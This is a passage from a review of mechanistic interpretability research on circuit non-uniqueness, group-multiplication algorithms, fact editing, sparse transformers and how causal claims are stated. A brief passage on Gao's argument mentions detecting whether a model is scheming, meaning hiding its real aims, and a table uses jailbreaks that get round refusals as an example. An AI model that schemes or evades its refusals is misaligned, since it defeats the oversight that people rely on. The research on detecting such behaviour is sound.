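They also prove that low-overlap circuits must exist under certain conditions. The proof ignores layer normalisation and assumes that each connection adds a fixed contribution to the logits over the prompts in question. Many different sets of connections then have nearly the same sum. If the right answer leads by a margin γ and a circuit changes no logit by more than γ/2, the answer stays the same. Suppose, for example, that ten connections each add 1 to the logit difference and the task needs at least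 3. Any three connections are enough, so there are 120 minimal circuits, and many pairs of them share no connections. Describing this model as adding up ten small contributions is better than saying it has 120 mechanisms for the task, and is close to the distributed view that Chen and colleagues favour.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers used the same task with words from four bands, sorted by how often each word occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,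 they ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to specialise. In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, but the difference in overlap was small (1.3 to 3.2 percentage points). In the largest model, only 15% of the connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all five conditions.

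To test whether the differences mattered, the team took the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the band's own words)

In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The ratio would be well below 1 if these connections were specialised. The ratios for the other models ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Only about 1% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three searches of the same band, so most of them reflect chance in the search. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits.

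The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the model gave the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so it shows that the bands store the answer in the same form but not that they compute it in the same way.

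Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their test could detect a difference between mechanisms, since otherwise finding none would not be convincing. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule were useless for the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when a model has them.

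The results suggest three reasons why circuits can differ: the search is unstable, one computation contains many adequate sets of connections, or the model has several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two. They say that testing for independent pathways would require a different experiment, selectively ablating several circuits. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this reading. Very few connections remain common to all 20 of their searches, but that is a harsh test of whether a stable core exists, because a connection with a 90% chance of appearing in each search would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. For this reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them select.

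They also recommend ablating edges rather than whole components. In the largest model, the common core's accuracy was 0.85 higher under the more lenient whole-component test, which made a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

### Prompts that need different mechanisms

The copying task may be unusually uniform. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* examines the possibility that prompts for one task need different mechanisms and a circuit search blends them together. The researchers first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They scored each circuit in Llama-3.1-8B from 0 (no better than an empty circuit) to 1 (as good as the full model).

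| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts does well on both tasks, but it isn't a mechanism the two tasks share. Of its connections, 15% are also in the addition circuit only, 55% in the entity-binding circuit only, 28% in both, and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough to conclude that all the prompts use one mechanism.

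The researchers then wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, or with letters in place of names. For each pair of variants, they checked whether a circuit found on one still worked on the other. The table combines results from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
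| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. In one example from Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

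Sequence completion is essentially the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and every pair of its variants transferred in both directions, so the two studies are compatible. Copying seems to use one mechanism across many kinds of input, while IOI and entity binding often do not. Chen and colleagues found something similar for IOI when they excluded the three connections through head 10.7 from their search. No circuit for the whole task then got above 80%, but the search still found accurate circuits for each order of the two names separately.

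One remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. The researchers recorded which connections mattered for each prompt, clustered prompts with similar patterns, and found a circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. The circuits clearly divided the prompts between them for four of these pairs, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. On the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random ones, so researchers can use this method to decide where to look for separate mechanisms but not to confirm them.

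### The dispute over group multiplication

The disagreements so far are about which parts of a network matter. Researchers have also disagreed about which algorithm a network uses, even when they could inspect all of its relevant parts. The networks in question had to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Given rearrangements a and b, the network has to output ab, the single rearrangement equivalent to applying b, then a.

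Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed an algorithm in *A Toy Model of Universality*, published in 2023. Mathematicians can assign each element a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, a network with one hidden layer converts a and b to matrices, multiplies these in the hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by:

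logit(c) = trace of ρ(ab) · ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For the matrices that describe card rearrangements, it counts the cards that ab and c send to the same position. The right answer scores 5, and no wrong answer can score more than 3, because two rearrangements can't differ in the position of exactly one card.

Their evidence was substantial. The input weights lay mostly in the directions such matrices would require, the hidden layer contained ρ(ab) in a form the output weights could use, and the logits followed the trace formula. Ablating these components ruined the network's performance, while ablating the rest did little harm.

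Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items and described a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset is a set of related group elements, such as all the rearrangements that send card i to position j. They found that individual neurons mostly distinguish between cosets, and they saw no need for matrix multiplication. In a simplified version, one neuron computes:

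h = ReLU( u(a) − v(b) )

Here v(b) is the position where b sends card i, and u(a) is the position from which a sends a card to j. These are equal exactly when ab sends card i to j. A second neuron computes the reverse difference, as in network B for XOR. If either neuron is active, ab does not send card i to j, and the network lowers the logit of every c that does. The network repeats this for all cards and positions, so only the right answer receives no penalty.

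This simplified version also explains why the first account's evidence could not establish which account is correct. If many such neurons number the positions in different ways, each misplaced card lowers the logit for c by about the same amount. The total reduction is then proportional to 5 minus the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position, so the logits follow the trace formula even though the network has not multiplied two matrices. The matrix for ab records which card goes where, so the hidden layer contains it under both accounts, and ablating it would hurt performance under both. The accounts differ in how the hidden neurons compute that information from a and b, and evidence about that step has to come from the neurons' weights.

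In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross went back to the weights in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure that neither account had described and combined elements of both. One consequence is that the networks are approximately equivariant, meaning that a change to an input shifts the logits in a matching way. If a becomes ga, the logit that belonged to c moves to gc, and the same holds for changes to b on the other side. With e for the element that changes nothing, a perfectly equivariant network would satisfy:

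logit of c, given a and b = logit of a⁻¹cb⁻¹, given e and e

For the right answer, c = ab, the element on the right-hand side is e. So if the network answered the pair (e, e) correctly, it would answer all 14,400 pairs correctly.

Real networks are only approximately equivariant, so Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into a proof about each network. They built an idealised version of the network from the explanation and calculated how far the real logits could be from its logits. Where the idealised network's margin was too large for this error to overcome, the real network had to be right. For 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

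The proofs gave the rival explanations a common test but did not show that one side had been right. To pass, an explanation must account for enough of the weights to predict the network's answers without running it on every input. The earlier accounts fell short because they were incomplete, which does not make them false. However, more than half of the networks got no guarantee of 95% or higher, and the test could not distinguish this explanation from a rival with an equally fast and tight proof. Since checking all 14,400 pairs is easy, the proof is useful for what it measures about the explanation.

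### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply to these results is that it was never reasonable to expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network both predict its behaviour and let a researcher control it, having two may be harmless. This reply holds only where the two explanations make the same predictions. Two circuits that both score 100% on IOI can behave differently on prompts outside the test set, and anyone who edits one of them needs to know whether the model also relies on the other.

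Explanations may also differ only in form, as the four XOR formulas clearly do and the 24 gate readings largely do. The problem remains, though, because networks A and B for XOR solve the task by different methods, and swaps between inputs can tell them apart.

A stricter test is often the most productive response to this problem. For example, Chen and colleagues tried this with a second search method. When its circuits only had to get the IOI answer right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's whole distribution over next tokens, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit therefore came from a lenient score. Swaps can also distinguish between interpretations of a gate that agree on every real input, because they can create combinations that no ordinary input produces, such as x = y = 0 in the XOR circuit.

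Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, no single circuit was the smallest, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out and using several kinds of evidence together, but acknowledge that there may be no set of criteria that singles out one explanation.

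### Testing whether two interpretations are equivalent

To count explanations, a researcher needs a rule for when two are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They argue that comparing individual circuits makes little sense when one interpretation can have many circuits and one circuit many interpretations, as Méloux and colleagues found, so they compare the full sets of implementations instead. Under their rule, XOR formulas 1 and 2 are equivalent if swapping the labels 0 and 1 is allowed.

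Whether two networks count as equivalent depends on how much detail the interpretation specifies. If it specifies only inputs and outputs, every network that solves the task implements it, and the rule counts them all as equivalent. If it specifies every weight, almost no two networks are equivalent. The nonlinear maps that match any algorithm to any network have the same effect as specifying too little detail.

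Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. It compares two models without requiring anyone to know what either one computes:

1. Find the components of model 1 that lie outside its circuit for the task, and alter them to produce a variant. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of model 1 into those of the variant and back. Do the same for model 1 and model 2.
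3. Record a 1 if model 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to model 2, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat with the roles of the models exchanged, for n rounds in total, and add up the results to get s.

congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |

If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. With 100 rounds and 130 ones out of a possible 200, congruity is 0.7.

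Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 networks for each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

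They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on IOI. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which would be far more useful than a list of matching components.

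The comparison between families is harder to interpret than the calibration. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and architecture as well as in their circuits, and any of these differences could make their activations less alike. A better control would be two unrelated families known to solve some task the same way. The method also requires a circuit to start from, because the circuit determines which components researchers can safely alter. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B would produce two very different lists of those components for the same model and task.

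## How much explanation each use requires

Several explanations can fit the same network, and whether that matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Changing a single answer may require very little knowledge of the mechanism. Predicting what the model will do on new inputs requires more, and guaranteeing that it will never do something requires a great deal.

### Changing a behaviour

The best-known test of whether locating a component helps change a behaviour concerns stored facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of denoising. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for a subject such as "The Space Needle", so the model no longer predicts "Seattle", and then restores clean activations at each layer. The tracing effect is the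 usual recovery score for denoising, measured on the probability of the right answer. A layer with an effect near 1 appears to carry the fact. On average, the effects were largest in early layers, and edits there worked well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. In each of nine layers, they compared a fact's tracing effect with how well ROME could install a false answer there:

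rewrite score = (probability of false answer after edit − before) / (1 − before)

Tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect in a layer and how well an edit there overwrote the fact (the rewrite score) was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

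These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The gap between the last layer and the rest probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held when they located facts by zeroing representations, a form of ablation.

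They suggest that a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT2-XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Under the logit lens, "South" became the original model's top prediction at layer 42, but "Germany" led from layer 24 in the edited model, so the new answer probably doesn't arise in the way the old one did. Tracing also pointed to different layers (16, 12 and 20) for three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. These are a few examples from a software demonstration, not a statistical test.

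Hase and colleagues chose layers by their effect on the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues asked whether choosing them by function works better. In three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they separated the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport from later components that use it to produce an answer. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and picked the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components so that the model would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

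Edits to the lookup layers beat edits to every other choice of components by more than 40% at producing the new answer on multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the editing data. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information in models whose edited components were selected by causal tracing, and about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers. Only one task supports this relearning result, because on the others the old facts came back either too easily or not at all, regardless of which components were edited.

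Someone who only wants to change the answer to one prompt can try editing several layers and keep the edit that works. Knowing which step a component carries out seems to help when the edit must still work after rephrasing and retraining, although a rough division into lookup and extraction was enough here.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An ablation score is an average over the prompts that produced it:

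effect on a prompt set = Σₖ (share of prompts of kind k) × (effect on kind k)

Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on one kind of prompt and by 0 on another. The average drop is 1.5 on an even mixture of the two, but 0.3 on a set with only 10% of the first kind. A researcher can't work out the two effects from the 1.5 alone, and a new set may contain a third kind of prompt that nobody has tested. To apply the result to a new set, the researcher has to know which property of a prompt makes the head matter, which is part of knowing the head's function.

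Joshi and colleagues make the same point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Activations in this layer predict whether the model refuses | Whether the layer produces refusals |
| Interventional | Changing these activations changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) |
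| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Ablation and patching provide interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues reserve "necessary" for the counterfactual claim about an individual prompt, which is stricter than the usual sense of an average drop in performance. A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without an edit, but the counterfactual claim has a definite answer only once someone specifies what else stays fixed. For example, when the edit ablates the Name Movers in the IOI circuit, someone must specify whether the backup heads stay fixed. Even then, the answer applies to a single prompt, and extending it to others again requires an account of how the model works.

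*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) shows what such an account can add. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with all other activations fixed at their averages over the training distribution. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

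Even after finding a small circuit, researchers still have to describe what it computes. Gao and colleagues did this by hand for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the table, a node is a single neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes.

| Task | Circuit described | How far the description goes |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 connections | Every step |
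| Close a list with one bracket or two | 7 nodes, 4 connections, after simplification | The main steps; 59 further channels and neurons left out |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 channels in two attention heads | An outline of two steps |

In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron in the first MLP detects either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

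Understanding the bracket circuit led to predictions about inputs outside the task that nobody could have made from an ablation score on short lists. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another triggers two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this is right, long lists should cause errors, because the average falls as tokens accumulate. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 40 tokens they average 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for one open bracket in 10 tokens. When Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, the full model closed them with one bracket too few. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error, as predicted. The long-list error also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

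Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how well descriptions of single weights hold up on new text. They zeroed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − intact loss) / (loss with the weight zeroed everywhere − intact loss)

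A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the damage, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

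In the ordinary model, more than half of the rules that seemed to work failed the first time the text changed. The remaining rules predict when a weight matters, but they don't describe what it computes.

### Assurance that a behaviour is absent

A claim that a model lacks some behaviour covers every relevant input and every component, so a list of necessary components can't establish it. Ordinary testing can only put an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs. If it never appears in n randomly drawn prompts, its rate on such prompts is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. The bound doesn't apply to prompts designed to elicit the behaviour.

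Examining a model's activations can show that information that seems to be gone is still there. After Guo and colleagues edited the components they had selected with causal tracing, a classifier could still read the athletes' original sports from early layers almost perfectly. A classifier's failure to find the information is much weaker evidence that it is gone, since it may be there in a form the classifier can't read. An ablation with no effect is also inconclusive when another component can take over.

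A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) writes that to answer even one question about a model perfectly, a researcher has to argue that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter considers this unattainable and adds that self-repair and negative heads make even approximate arguments hard in practice.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) suggest that guarantees about critical systems may need more precise explanations than steering or monitoring does. The closest thing to such a guarantee is a compact proof of minimum accuracy, like those Wu and colleagues built for group multiplication. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Ruling out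 a behaviour would also require a tighter bound than most of these proofs provide, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy still allows failure on one input in twenty, and the behaviour could occur on those inputs.

### Partial and complete understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of this precision to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for proxy tasks, measurable problems chosen because solving them would bring progress towards an ultimate goal. They consider partial understanding good enough if it helps on these tasks. Joshi and colleagues agree that this avoids relying on internal scores that reveal little about a model's structure. But they argue that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the real goal. They cite classifiers, built on sparse autoencoder features,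 that failed when the kind of input changed.

Gao argues for full understanding, mainly for cases where rival hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming (hiding its real aims). Gao compares current experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also expects that safety methods will carry over better to future models if people understand them, or will at least give some warning before they fail.

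As evidence of progress, Gao notes that the sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks roughly as complex as IOI, whereas every head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because researchers trained the sparse models to be interpretable. Gao also concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

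Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one through learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a smaller effect. The method is useful for changing the dense model's behaviour, but it falls far short of fully explaining the model.

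The two programmes may be closer than their names suggest. The commenter who called a perfect answer unattainable still wanted ambitious research to continue, and questioned whether approximate understanding should count as ambitious. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) also credits both sides with something important.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say a complete explanation must give a causal chain from input to output "without any unexplained gaps" and make testable predictions. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. The IOI circuit doesn't meet this standard because it omits the MLPs and only partly explains the S-Inhibition heads. The quotation-mark circuit comes much closer. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi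 also hold that the right precision depends on the purpose, so it makes sense to define a finished explanation as a gap-free chain and accept less for many uses.

To compare explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They give the most weight to three:

- **Simplicity:** the explanation has few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates it.
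- **Fruitfulness:** it succeeds on observations that nobody used to form it, as the bracket-averaging account did on long lists.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small change to the explanation E increases ln P(data | E) − complexity(E). An added exception that raises the first term by 2 and the complexity by 5 makes the explanation worse.

Circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one task at a time. Explanatory virtues like these can conflict, so they don't always settle a dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure simplicity.

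### How papers state causal claims

Readers need to know what a paper claims to judge whether its evidence is enough. Lin and Liu argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) that authors often leave this unclear. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures the outcome of an intervention. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that outcome supports the causal claim. For activation patching, the assumptions are that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the score captures the behaviour of interest.

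They audited two sets of papers:

| | 10 papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | One | Two, working independently |
| Material | Abstracts and main text | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that treat a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26, depending on how disagreements were settled |

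Lin and Liu selected the 10 papers deliberately, so they say the counts can't show how common the problem is. A more serious weakness is that the larger audit relied on abstracts, which rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The zero out of 30 is therefore little evidence about the main texts, even though Lin and Liu treat it as their robust finding. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether authors had disclosed their assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

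In a separate pilot, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. That estimate depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each core one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. The requirement would still have been useful for the IOI circuit, because later work on dormant pathways and backup heads is directly relevant to the assumptions.

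### Wordings for each level of evidence

With invented figures, suitable wordings might be:

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier reads information from activations | "On these prompts, a classifier can read the position of the first 'John' from head X's output." | "Head X computes the position." |
| An ablation, with random baselines and checks on other tasks | "Mean-ablating head X lowers the IOI score by 40% on these prompts, far more than ablating matched random heads does." | "Head X performs IOI." |
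| A circuit works with everything else ablated | "This circuit alone keeps 90% of the score under mean ablation." | "This is the IOI circuit." |
| An edit changes the answer | "Editing layer 6 changes the answer on the tested prompts and their paraphrases." | "Layer 6 stores the fact." |
| Swaps match predictions made in advance | "Swapping head X's output changed the answer in 94% of the cases where a position signal should change it." | "Head X is the model's position detector." |
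| The account predicts behaviour on new kinds of input | "The averaging account also predicted the model's errors on long lists." | "The model always counts brackets this way." |
| A search for a behaviour finds nothing | "We found no instance in 1,000 random prompts, under the listed attacks, or after the retraining described." | "The model cannot do this." |
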